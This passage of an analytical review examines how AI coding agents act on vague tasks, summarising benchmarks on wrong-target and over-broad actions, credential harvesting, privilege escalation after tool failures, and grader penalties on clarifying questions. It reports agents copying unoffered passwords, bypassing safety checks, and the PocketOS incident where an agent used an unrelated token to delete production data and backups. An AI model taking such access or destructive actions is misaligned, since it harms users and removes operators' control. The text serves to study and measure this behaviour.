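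They ran the prompts on five harness-model pairs, with confirmation prompts switched off. A run was a safe success if the agent did the intended thing and nothing more. Otherwise, the agent could cross two boundaries: acting on the wrong target, or acting too broadly, for example by running a command that affected more than the task required or reached something belonging to another owner. The shares in the table are of runs in which the agent acted.

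| Result | Target fully named | Target at its vaguest |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Over-broad action | 31.4% | 87.0% |
| Both wrong target and over-broad | 8.9% | 70.7% |
| Over-broad on the right target | 22.5% | 16.3% |

The paper doesn't report the last two rows, which are calculated from the others. Every run in which the agent acted either succeeded safely or broke at least one boundary, so 91.4% broke at least one when the target was vaguest. Subtracting the 75.1% with a wrong target leaves 16.3% that were over-broad only.

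At the vaguest level, most of the over-broad runs also hit the wrong target. But overreach also became more common among runs that avoided a wrong target, rising from about 25% (22.5 of 90.4) to about 65% (16.3 of 24.9). We can't tell from these figures whether agents guessed at one object or covered several possibilities, because an agent that deleted every branch matching "the old one" would count as both wrong and over-broad. Judging from the logs, the researchers think agents guessed, inferring a plausible object from what was around them and acting on it.

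UnderSpecBench measures guessing and over-broad action. It doesn't count logins or credentials that agents obtained and kept, so it can't show how often agents take access just in case.

Its abstract gives the share of runs that broke a boundary as 55.8% to 67.8%, but this counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Of all runs, 27.0% to 46.3% broke one. The figures in the next table are percentages of all runs. "Stopped" means that the agent ended with an analysis, a plan or a dry run instead of an action or a question.

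| Harness and model | Acted | Broke a boundary | Safe success | Asked | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 27.9 | 19.8 | 38.3 | 10.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 27.0 | 21.4 | 44.5 | 7.0 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 32.2 | 25.3 | 10.5 | 25.7 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 32.6 | 15.5 | 31.8 | 18.6 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 46.3 | 36.8 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

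DeepSeek-v4 nearly always acted, so it had the most safe successes but also violated the most boundaries. It would have ranked first on a test that counted only completed tasks.

Codex-5.1-mini asked clarifying questions in 10.5% of runs in the OpenCode harness and 31.8% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, which the researchers think may offer the model a more obvious way to ask. But the share of runs that broke a boundary stayed at about 32%, and safe successes fell from 25.3% to 15.5%. The extra questions seem to have replaced dry runs and correct actions more than mistakes, so an agent that asks more often doesn't necessarily ask when it would otherwise make a mistake.

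Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the intended action became vaguer. In Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 asked in 30.2% of runs when the action was clearest, 63.1% at the third level and 49.6% at the vaguest. The researchers suggest that an agent can see several branches and ask which one the user means, whereas a vague intention gives it nothing specific to ask about. This fits the earlier finding that agents respond better to a gap they run into than to something that is absent.

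Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would reach shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). UnderSpecBench didn't test whether agents are similarly indifferent to exposure when they request logins. If they are, they won't weigh the risks of access as the earlier comparison requires.

Some overreach came from the systems as much as from the agents. Agents acted too broadly in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% on infrastructure tasks, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% on the other kinds of task. Changing a shared routing rule or quota affects everything that depends on it, even if the agent meant to change only one service. A reviewer who finds that an agent overreached should therefore check whether a narrower option existed.

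### Removing the statement of what is allowed

*Overeager Coding Agents* varies what the user says about permission while keeping the task the same. Qu and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios in which an agent can finish a harmless request without overstepping, and tested them on four coding harnesses and six models, for about 7,500 runs in total. They used fixed rules, rather than a language model, to check whether the agent had changed something outside its scope or read a file the scenario marked as sensitive. In a sample of 50 runs, the rules flagged every violation that human reviewers found, but the reviewers considered about a quarter of the flagged runs acceptable.

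The 17.1-point increase from removing the permission statement, mentioned earlier, was for GLM-4.6 in Claude Code on a separate set of 76 scenarios. In the same harness, the rate rose by 17.2 points for MiniMax-M2.7 (from 3.9% to 21.1%) and by 11.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 3.9% to 15.8%).

These figures probably overstate the general effect. The researchers had selected the 76 scenarios by hand, and when they generated the set again with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the 500 scenarios, which also varied the files, the distractions and the style of the request, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 11.8% of runs with a statement of what was out of scope and 14.4% without one. That 2.6-point difference could easily be due to chance, as could the 3.1-point difference for MiniMax-M2.7.

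The harness mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands. The researchers think OpenHands' rate was low because it asks before it continues. But they had turned off its confirmation setting for these tests, so another feature may be responsible.

The study measures overly broad actions, including some reads of sensitive files. Removing the statement changed what the agent knew about its permissions but not what it knew about the user's goal, so the comparison doesn't test whether the agent takes extra access just in case.

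### Agents that pick up credentials

Of the scenarios in these tests, the "credential hoarding" group in that study comes closest to testing for access taken just in case. In its 30 scenarios, the agent can reach passwords or tokens that the user hasn't offered.

In one case, the user asks the agent to deploy a service to staging, the environment where a company tests software before release. The working folder contains a history of shell commands, one of which includes a database password. Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, searched the history for the password, wrote it into a new configuration file and ran the deployment.

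The agent took a password nobody had offered it and left a second copy on disk, which increased the exposure. But it took the password for a specific step and used it immediately. The user's request was clear to it, so uncertainty about the task wasn't the reason. Under the log-reading procedure, this is unauthorised access with a definite purpose.

The table gives the rates for the whole group, from a repeat of the main experiment.

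| Harness | Runs in which the agent broke a credential rule |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26.7% |
| Codex CLI | 16.7% |
| OpenHands | 10.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 9.3% |

The Claude Code figure appears to rest on one model and eight of 30 runs, so it is only a rough estimate. The harnesses also ran different sets of models, which makes the ranking unreliable.

The rates combine different behaviours. In the staging scenario, one rule flags an agent for searching the command history and another for writing the password to a file. An agent that searched the history, noted the password and never needed it might have been hedging, while one that used it was not. The stored runs include every command in order, so these cases can be separated. Someone could apply the four steps to those records and count the credentials that agents took before any step called for them. That would measure acquisition, but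 showing that an unclear task caused it would also require versions of the tasks that omit a fact.

A follow-up study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found that credential problems were among the easiest to provoke. The study built a pool of 1,000 harmless-looking scenarios and ran 500 tests on each of 20 pairings of harness and model. After covering every kind of scenario, the software used more of the remaining runs on the kinds that had made each pairing overstep. It also added pressure, such as a claim that a demonstration was five minutes away, an invitation to clean up anything else, or a planted file containing a key.

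Agents overstepped in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. The lowest rate was 4.80%, for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI, and the highest was 57.20%, for GLM-5 in OpenHands. The harness accounted for 56.1% of the explained variation between model-harness pairings, the model for 20.8%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest.

The researchers say these percentages show how often the method could provoke overreach and aren't rates for ordinary use. The scoring was also broad, counting any run that unexpectedly added or removed a file, even if the user would have been happy with the change.

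The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands overstepped in 1.1% of runs in the earlier study and 42.8% in this one, and OpenHands went from the safest harness to the worst. The researchers suggest that the rule about files and the steering of runs towards productive scenarios explain much of the general increase. A company choosing a harness should check which actions a test counted before relying on its ranking.

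Of the 26 scenarios that worked on at least 80% of the pairings they were tried on, 12 involved credentials. In the example that Qu and colleagues describe in most detail, the user asks the agent to move an old database to a new format and reuse the existing configuration. The agent opens a file of live production credentials and copies the production database's connection string into the migration script. The agent could have kept the string out of the script by using a variable name instead.

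Here too the agent has an immediate use for what it takes, and its mistake is in how it handles the secret. Four of the 12 credential scenarios gave the agent permission, explicitly or by implication, so some of those results may reflect the rule about added files rather than misuse of a credential. *SNARE* measures over-broad action under pressure, with some acquisition mixed in. It doesn't test whether a missing fact leads agents to take more.

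### Stronger tools after a failure

An agent that takes too much power may only be trying to get past an error. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* isolates this behaviour in 544 simulated scenarios with clear tasks. In each, the agent can choose from three tools with limited privileges and three with broader ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could do the job alone, so the agent never needed the broader privileges.

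The simulation made calls to the weaker tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to privileges, such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns and could retry, switch to another weak tool, move to a stronger one or stop. A run counted against the agent if it used a stronger tool before trying every weaker one.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

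In the paper, GPT-5.2 made 48 of its 53 over-privileged choices after a weaker tool had failed. It chose a stronger tool first in 5 scenarios, after one failure in 13, and after two failures in 35. No stage had more scenarios left than the one before it, so the increase means that each failure made the model more likely to use excess power.

The study measures one way agents acquire excess access, since the stronger tools give them more data or authority than the task needs. But the researchers suggest that the failures made agents doubt whether the weaker tools would work, so they took the extra access in response to obstacles, not because the task was unclear.

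The kinds of excess also differ from what one would expect if agents were hedging. For most models, the most common were taking administrator-level authority and bypassing safety checks, and the least common was extending an action to more users or systems than the task involved. This suggests a rough guide for reading logs. An agent that has met an obstacle tends to take more power over the system it is already using, while one would expect an agent that doesn't know which system is right to take access to several. The guide will sometimes fail, because one administrator token may open all four of the manager's systems, so a reviewer should still check whether an error or an open question came before the agent took the access.

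Training an agent to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from taking more access than it needs. An existing safety-training method cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The requests in the scenarios that measure over-privileged choices are harmless, so the model has nothing to refuse. Training that rewarded the model for sticking to weaker tools worked better.

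### The PocketOS deletion

An incident at PocketOS, which makes booking and customer-management software for car-rental companies, shows how an agent can do damage when it meets an obstacle, finds a credential and guesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and the data was on Railway, a cloud hosting service.

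*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, is the most detailed account. He writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent the deletion command, which turned out to destroy production data.

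Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses. He says he didn't know that it also allowed the holder to delete volumes, and that he wouldn't have stored it if he had. He also says Railway didn't let users limit a token to one operation or environment.

The log-reading procedure shows fairly clearly that the agent did not take access just in case. After an error, the agent decided to delete the volume, and so needed a token before it started looking for one. It obtained one token and used it. In reacting to the obstacle, it took a credential nobody had given it for the task, then guessed what the command would affect.

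The evidence about the guess is weak. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model can produce a plausible explanation of a past action without access to whatever caused it. Crane is also an injured party in a dispute with both suppliers, though he describes the sequence of events in enough detail for them to challenge it.

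The case does illustrate the risk of holding unneeded access. PocketOS had a token that gave far more access than PocketOS needed or knew about, and this did no damage until an agent found the token. An agent that collects four logins in case one is useful creates the same kind of risk for the next agent or program that finds them.

Tom's Hardware later reported that PocketOS got its data back. It quotes Railway as saying that deletions through its API used to take effect immediately, while deletions on its website were delayed by 48 hours. Railway says both are now delayed. The delay gives customers time to reverse a mistaken deletion, but it wouldn't stop an agent with an overly powerful token from reading or copying customer records.

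## How a penalty on questions can favour broad access

The agent at PocketOS took a token to get past an error. A grader that penalizes questions but not logins could give agents a different reason to take access. The argument for this has five premises.

1. Graders charge for questions. Some take off points for each one, and others score a turn that ends in a question as a failure.
2. Training on those scores makes agents ask less.
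3. An agent that doesn't ask is still unsure what the user wants, and wide access works under several readings of the task.
4. Graders take nothing off for access the task didn't need.
5. Agents keep the habit in settings where a user could have answered.

If all five hold, a penalty meant to spare users needless interruptions leads agents to collect access they don't need.

### The manager's request as a grader scores it

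Suppose the grader in the customer-loss example counts effort, delay and whether the figures are right, but ignores exposure. With the example's invented numbers, taking all four logins then scores 0.81, taking one at a time 0.78, and guessing billing 0.39. Asking scores 0.89 before the penalty, which comes on top of the 0.05 the example already assigns to the real burden of the interruption. If the penalty is more than 0.08, an agent that maximises its score takes all four logins instead of asking.

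The grader's score falls from 0.89 to 0.81, while the true value, which counts exposure, falls from 0.89 to 0.51. A developer who watches only the scores would miss most of the damage.

Changing one assumption at a time changes both the limit and what the agent does beyond it.

| Situation | Asking is best up to a penalty of | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Grader ignores exposure | 0.08 | All four logins |
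| Grader ignores exposure, and later logins cause no delay | 0.06 | One login at a time |
| Grader charges for exposure | 0.21 | One login at a time |
| Only the manager knows the answer, and grader ignores exposure | 0.50 | A guess |

When later logins cause no delay, requesting them one at a time scores 0.83. This strategy is searching rather than hedging, and its true value is 0.73. A delay penalty of just over 0.02 per later request makes taking all four logins score highest again. The argument therefore depends almost as much on the grader rewarding speed as on it penalising questions.

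A grader that checks only the final table ignores effort, delay and interruption. Under this grader, asking scores 0.95 minus the penalty, and both ways of collecting logins score 0.85. Once the penalty exceeds 0.10, the agent scores higher by collecting logins than by asking, but collecting them all at once doesn't raise its score further.

The penalty is largest, at 0.89, when the grader treats a question as the end of the run and gives it zero. Asking then scores worse than even guessing.

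### What graders charge for a question

Some published training rewards charge openly. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant to answer ambiguous questions with this reward:

R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

The researchers measured accuracy from 0 to 100 and set the penalty for each question, α, at 0, 2 or 20 points and the penalty for each word, β, at 0.1, 0.7 or 5 points. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) gave a model 1 point for identifying the object a shopper meant and deducted 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.1 for each question. *AgentAsk* (2025), which trains a model to ask questions within a team of agents, does not penalise the first recent question but does penalise repeats. It also deducts a point when a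 further question is still needed.

These penalties aren't necessarily excessive. Berant and colleagues vary the penalty because a driver who can't read a long answer and someone at a desk may want different things. A penalty of twenty points, a fifth of the score for a perfect answer, could be fair for one user and far too large for another. These rewards also come from research on fairly small models, so they don't show what penalties large developers use when they train the agents they sell.

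A grader can also penalize questions unintentionally, by giving the agent nobody to ask. In *AM-Bench*, agents that sensibly stopped to ask got no answer and usually did not finish the task.

UnderSpecBench, the test in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, also runs agents with nobody to answer their questions, and the main runs of *Ambig-DS* had no ask tool. In UnderSpecBench, not every run without an action counts as a failure. But a run that ends in a question can't count as a safe success, so a ranking based only on safe successes would give asking a question the same score as deleting the wrong branch.

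Other current tests, including *LHAW*, *Ambig-SWE*, *iPrefBench* and *CONTRA*, do supply a simulated user or prepared answers, but their designers set out to study questions. Pu and colleagues had to build an ask tool to study questions on three existing agent tests. A benchmark changes an agent's behaviour only if developers train on it or use it to choose models, so the lack of a user in a test could create a penalty on questions but doesn't prove that such a penalty has shaped any agent.

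### Raters who judge one reply

In an older version of the argument, the penalty comes from raters, the people or models that compare two replies and pick the better one. Developers use these preferences to adjust a model after its initial training. A clarifying question can look worse than a complete answer because the rater sees it before it has had any benefit.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for this bias in UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferred and rejected replies. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. The count includes every question in a reply, not just clarifying ones, and the preferences are synthetic, so the gap doesn't show what human raters dislike.

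They also tested how preference training affected "grounding acts", the moves people make to check that they understand each other. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". Language models played the expert in recorded conversations, and the researchers compared the replies with what the human expert had said at the same point. In Llama 7B models trained on human feedback, the rate of grounding acts fell by an average of 7.0% under one training method and 12.1% under another.

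The evidence about clarifying questions is thinner than that summary suggests. As preference training of another model, Mistral 7B, went on, the placement of its clarifying questions matched the human experts' less and less. But these questions made up 0.5% of its replies before preference training and 0.9% after, compared with about 3% for the human experts, and those rates are too low to show a fall. Across the experiment, preference training seems to have made models worse at choosing when to check their understanding, and it also made some of them check less.

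Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that the problem came from judging a single turn. They instead let the conversation continue before anyone chooses between responses. Suppose two people send the same question about football but mean different sports. A direct answer suits only one of them. If the model asks which sport they mean, each can reply, see the answer that follows and judge the question by that answer. The question then satisfies both people, so it wins. If the two responses tie, the direct answer wins, which builds in a small penalty for asking.

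The researchers simulated the raters, using datasets in which several people had answered the same question. Training three small models on these longer judgements made their answers match the expected ones 4 to 5% better than standard preference training did. This supports judging a question by what follows it, but the idea that single-turn judging caused models to ask too little is still the researchers' speculation.

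Both studies are now dated, since their models are from 2023 and 2024. Later experiments replace the rater with an explicit reward, which makes the effect of a penalty on questions easier to see.

### What training does to asking

Berant and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest evidence that penalizing questions makes a model ask less often. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on conversations with a simulated user and stated the penalties for questions and words in its prompt. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that can be read in several ways, the model asked for clarification in 55% of conversations when questions carried no penalty, 43% when the penalty was 2 points per question, and 18% when it was 20. For a smaller model tested on questions about financial tables, the rates were 35%, 29% and 12%.

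The trained model still asked questions, at close to the best rate given the penalties. For each ambiguous question, the researchers worked out which sequence of actions earned the most reward under those penalties. That ideal policy would have asked in 36% of conversations on AmbigQA and 43% on the financial tables, and the trained model asked in 40% and 43%. On the financial tables, it asked about ambiguous questions more than twice as often as before training, even though training penalized asking, because its original ask rate was too low.

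A small penalty need not stop a model from asking useful questions. When two jackets still fit the shopper's description in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's game, a guess is right half the time and scores 0 on average, while asking a question leads to a correct answer and scores 0.9 after the 0.1 penalty. A model first trained to imitate an ideal questioner asked at least one question in every ambiguous case. It was then trained with the 0.1 penalty using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. The model kept asking questions in all five training runs.

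However, training sometimes stopped the model from asking a second question even when the benefit outweighed the penalty. In one of the five runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 of the 11,035 training cases. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed more. Models trained with ArCHer, a different method, also tended to stop one question too early. The 0.1 penalty doesn't justify stopping early, since the calculation for the two jackets is the same whether or not the model has already asked about something else. GRPO may be part of the cause, because it gives a whole conversation one score, so a useful question and a useless one in the same conversation get equal credit.

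Asking can also stay rare when the grader doesn't penalise questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, started from a model that had learned to answer questions about financial tables but never asked any. When they rewarded only the quality of its final answer, it learned to ask for clarification on 8.7% of ambiguous queries. When they also rewarded it for asking when the query was ambiguous and for getting a helpful reply, it asked on 87.3% of them. Its answers improved too, from 0.683 to 0.795 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so the model trained on answers alone had failed to learn to ask questions that would have helped. A trained agent's low rate of asking is therefore not enough to show that its grader penalised questions.

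This is partly because training can reinforce only what an agent tries. Suppose an agent is trained with GRPO on the manager's request, with a penalty of 0.10 for asking, so that asking scores 0.79 on average and taking four logins scores 0.81. If half the attempts ask and half guess billing, the average score is 0.59. Asking scores above that, so training encourages it despite the penalty. Once some attempts take four logins, training encourages both asking and taking the logins, but the logins slightly more. Asking falls below the average only when attempts with four logins outnumber guesses by more than 20 to 1.

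Luck also affects whether each attempt succeeds, and it can easily hide a difference of 0.02. A penalty just above the limit may therefore have no visible effect for a long time. Counting every question as a failure would work much faster, because asking would score below the average from the start.

### Why access might take the place of questions

An agent penalized for asking questions still doesn't know which system the manager wants. If it stops asking, it has to do something else, and getting logins to all four systems is attractive because the agent can then act on any interpretation of the request. This works only if the agent can find the answer in the systems or will learn it at a later step.

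People who set up software often make the same choice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent working on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. With one common kind of token, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. A token that could only read one repository would have prevented an attack the paper describes. But it would interrupt the user's next task, fixing a failing build, because that requires writing code. It would also interrupt the task after that if it involved another repository.

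The same paper cites an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. These figures make it plausible that broad access is worthwhile when the next task is uncertain. But in these cases a person granted the access in advance, so the figures don't show an agent choosing broad access because it couldn't ask questions.

The nearest parallel to broad access in training is an answer that covers several readings of a request. Berant and colleagues' model could ask a question, answer one reading or answer several at once. Suppose asking would raise expected accuracy by 15 points, and so would covering two readings. If the penalty for a question is 20 points, asking lowers the score by 5. If covering the second reading takes 20 extra words and the penalty is 0.1 points per word, covering both raises the score by 13, so the model should do that.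 If the penalty is 5 points per word, the extra words lose 100 points, and the model should guess one reading.

The trained model covered several readings less often as the penalty on words rose, from 29% of conversations at the lowest penalty to 15% at the middle one and 9% at the highest. By analogy, an agent would take fewer extra logins if the grader penalized them. But the main results relate covering several readings to the penalty on words, not the penalty on questions, so they don't show whether a higher penalty on questions pushes the model towards covering more readings. Also, unlike an extra login, a long answer creates no exposure, and the user can skip the part that doesn't apply.

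Graders differ in whether they penalize unneeded access. According to *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, most tests of agents in software and operations score completion and capability. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that a run can use more authority than its task allows and still end with the right answer, so a grader that checks only the answer can't penalize the excess. The paper proposes a reward that penalizes only authority beyond what the task needs, so an agent loses nothing for a login it has to use.

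Some tests already check more than the agent's answer. *AM-Bench* checks for broken access rules, and UnderSpecBench checks for over-broad actions. But a grader that catches forbidden tools may still miss an agent that takes four permitted logins when it needs only one. In the manager's company, no rule forbids taking all four, so a check for broken rules would find nothing wrong.

### Whether the habit carries over

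An agent trained where nobody can answer its questions may later work for a manager who can. The argument depends on the agent continuing to take logins even then, which is the premise with the least evidence.

Some findings suggest that an agent's reluctance to ask questions is not a fixed habit. Berant and colleagues' model asked less as the penalty per question rose, even at penalties it had never seen in training. Pu and colleagues got a similar effect without any training by describing the user as busy or waiting. If agents respond to such information, a deployer might undo a learned reluctance to ask by telling the agent that the user is available.

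Telling a model the penalty for asking questions doesn't reliably make it ask less as the penalty rises. When Berant and colleagues gave the same penalty information to Gemini 2.5 Flash without training it, the model asked more as the penalty rose, in 24%, 34% and then 50% of conversations. Gemini 3 Flash asked less, going from 34% to 22%. An agent trained under one constant penalty that its prompt never mentioned would find it harder to adjust than either model, because it would never have seen the penalty change.

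A model that has learned when to ask questions can also ask selectively on unfamiliar material. Li and colleagues gave two sets of general-knowledge questions to the model they had trained on financial tables. It asked for clarification on about 6% of one set and 9% of the other, far below its rate on ambiguous queries about the tables, and its answers stayed about as accurate as the original model's. These tests do not show whether a habit of collecting access would carry over in the same way, because none of the models could request a login.

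### Guessing instead of gathering

The most serious objection is that an agent that stops asking will usually just guess. Silent assumptions take no extra steps, and the runs in UnderSpecBench and *iPrefBench* showed that agents already make many.

In the manager's case, a guess scores badly only because billing is right 40% of the time. A guess is worth its chance of being right minus 0.01, so it beats four logins once the agent is more than 82% sure. It also beats them when only the manager knows the answer. An agent that overrates its first idea would guess far more often than the example recommends. A penalty on questions could then do harm by producing confident wrong reports, even without any extra logins.

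A reviewer who suspects the agent guessed instead of asking should compare the report with what the manager wanted, while one who suspects it hedged by acquiring broad access has to check the access log. The argument for broad access is strongest when the missing fact is in systems the agent can open, logins are quick to get, and the agent knows it is unsure.

### When a charge is fair

Interruptions are a burden, and a grader that ignored them would encourage needless questions. Such questions can also make answers worse. When Li and colleagues forced an untrained model to ask before every answer about the financial tables, its answer score fell from 0.31 to 0.18. On similar queries, Berant and colleagues found that requiring their own untrained model to ask a question raised its accuracy from 52 to 63 points when the query was ambiguous but lowered it from 72 to 69 when the query was clear.

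Removing every penalty on questions would therefore be a poor remedy. Even a fair penalty can lead to the same mistake as an excessive one if exposure isn't penalised. Suppose the manager is presenting to a client, so an interruption really does carry a burden of 0.20. Asking is then worth 0.74, and four logins are worth 0.51. A grader that ignores exposure scores the logins at 0.81, so it favours them. This happens whenever the real burden of an interruption is above 0.13. The error comes from penalising interruptions but not exposure, and a developer can correct it by lowering the penalty on questions or by adding one for exposure.

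### Models that ask often

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested whether chat assistants asked for missing information. Twelve older models scored under 10%, but the newest group, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. We would expect current models to ask few questions if graders generally punished asking. Developers evidently found some way to produce models that ask, so it is hard to argue that preference training must suppress questions.

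The scores come from chat assistants answering a single query and may not hold for agents in the middle of a job. Even in chat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model that scored 67%, did worse after almost any addition to the query, such as a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant. The agents in UnderSpecBench also varied widely in how often they asked questions. Differences between developers' graders could explain this, but so could differences in the harness or in other parts of training.

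Models that frequently ask questions are evidence against the claim that graders have already made agents reluctant to ask, but not against the claim that a large enough penalty on questions would favour broad access.

### Broad access without a penalty

Agents also take excess access when they have nothing to clarify. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* suggests that after a failure an agent may put finishing the task ahead of least privilege. Its simulated tasks were clear, so asking what the user wanted would not have helped. A reward for completion could therefore lead agents both to guess without asking and to take excess access, even without a penalty on questions.

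UnderSpecBench makes a claim of this kind. It argues that rewarding completion selects for agents that act when they should hold back, and it recommends training that rewards agents for asking when the target is unclear. Its experiment didn't test the claim about rewards. It compared existing agents under different instructions and didn't train any, so the agents' readiness to act could have other causes.

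### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to vary the penalty on questions and measure how much access agents then acquire. Berant and colleagues come closest. They vary the penalty, but their model can cover several interpretations by giving a longer answer, not by acquiring more access.

In a direct test, researchers could train copies of one agent that differ only in their penalties. The question penalty could be 0, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 on the scale of the manager's example, and half the copies would also lose points for access they didn't need. All the copies would then do the same tasks for a simulated user who can answer questions. The fact the agent needs would sometimes be in the instruction, sometimes in one of the systems and sometimes known only to the user. The researchers would count questions, wrong guesses and unneeded logins.

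The rival explanations predict different results. If a penalty on questions favours broad access, unneeded logins should rise with the penalty when one of the systems contains the missing fact, and rise much less among the copies penalised for excess access. If agents mostly guess, wrong answers should rise while logins stay level. If pressure to finish is the cause, agents should take unneeded logins even when the instruction is complete and the penalty is zero. Agents might also take extra logins only during training and go back to asking once a user is available.

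An easier first step, which needs no training, would be to repeat Pu and colleagues' comparison of busy and waiting users on tasks where several logins are available, and record which ones the agent takes. This would test whether an agent that expects questions to be unwelcome takes more access instead of asking, but not whether training with a grader can produce this behaviour.

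## Grading and training an agent to ask when it pays

A designer who wants an agent to ask only worthwhile questions has to decide whether the test includes someone who can answer, how much to reward a good question, and how much to penalize needless questions and access the agent didn't need. Recent research covers questions in some detail but access much less.

### Giving the agent someone to ask

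*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks. Human annotators put gaps into each task, usually three to five. For example, one database task is to count the "quick" pit stops, but it doesn't give a time limit. Of the gaps, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. The agent can ask questions through a tool that uses a language model to compare each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing fact. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

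HiL-Bench is designed to make asking the only way to succeed. It excludes any missing detail that an agent could fill in by searching or by guessing a common default, such as retrying three times. It keeps a task only if models almost never solved it without asking and at least one model usually solved it when given all the facts. It therefore measures well whether agents ask about what they can't find out, but not whether they know when a guess is good enough.

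Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had only the instruction and the ask tool. A test that lets the agent ask only at the start would therefore miss much of its ability to notice and ask about gaps.

### Scoring the questions

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with Ask-F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a task has three gaps and an agent asks four questions, two of which are relevant and resolve two of the gaps.

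Precision = relevant questions / all questions = 2/4 = 0.50

Recall = gaps resolved / all gaps = 2/3 = 0.67

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues describe an agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps. Its recall is 0.80 and its precision is 0.08. The ordinary average of the two is 0.44, but the agent's Ask-F1 is 0.145.

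However, Ask-F1 doesn't measure how much each answer is worth. Suppose one agent asks two questions and resolves two of three gaps, while another asks five and resolves all three. The first scores 0.80 and the second 0.75, but only the second could have passed, because no agent can pass a HiL-Bench task with a gap unresolved. A designer should therefore report task success alongside Ask-F1 and not choose between agents on Ask-F1 alone.

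The scoring has two other drawbacks. The tool matches each question to at most one gap, so an agent that combines two related questions to interrupt the user less gets only one answer. Every task also has gaps, so HiL-Bench never tests whether an agent can proceed without asking when its instructions are complete.

### How current models do

The table gives results for six of the ten models tested. Precision, recall and Ask-F1 cover both kinds of task, and a task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

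| Model | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Programming tasks solved | Database tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 32% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 49% | 44% | 9% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 43% | 5% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 50% | 42% | 15% | 39% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 29% | 40% | 0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 25% | 34% | 1% | 17% |

When given all the facts, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 67% to 85% of the programming tasks and 86% to 91% of the database tasks. Most of their failures with the ask tool therefore came from not getting the facts or not using them. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

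Recall seems to matter more than Ask-F1 for solving tasks. On the database tasks, GPT-5.5 had a higher Ask-F1 than Claude Opus 4.7 (59% against 51%) but lower recall (52% against 63%), and it solved fewer tasks (27% against 39%).

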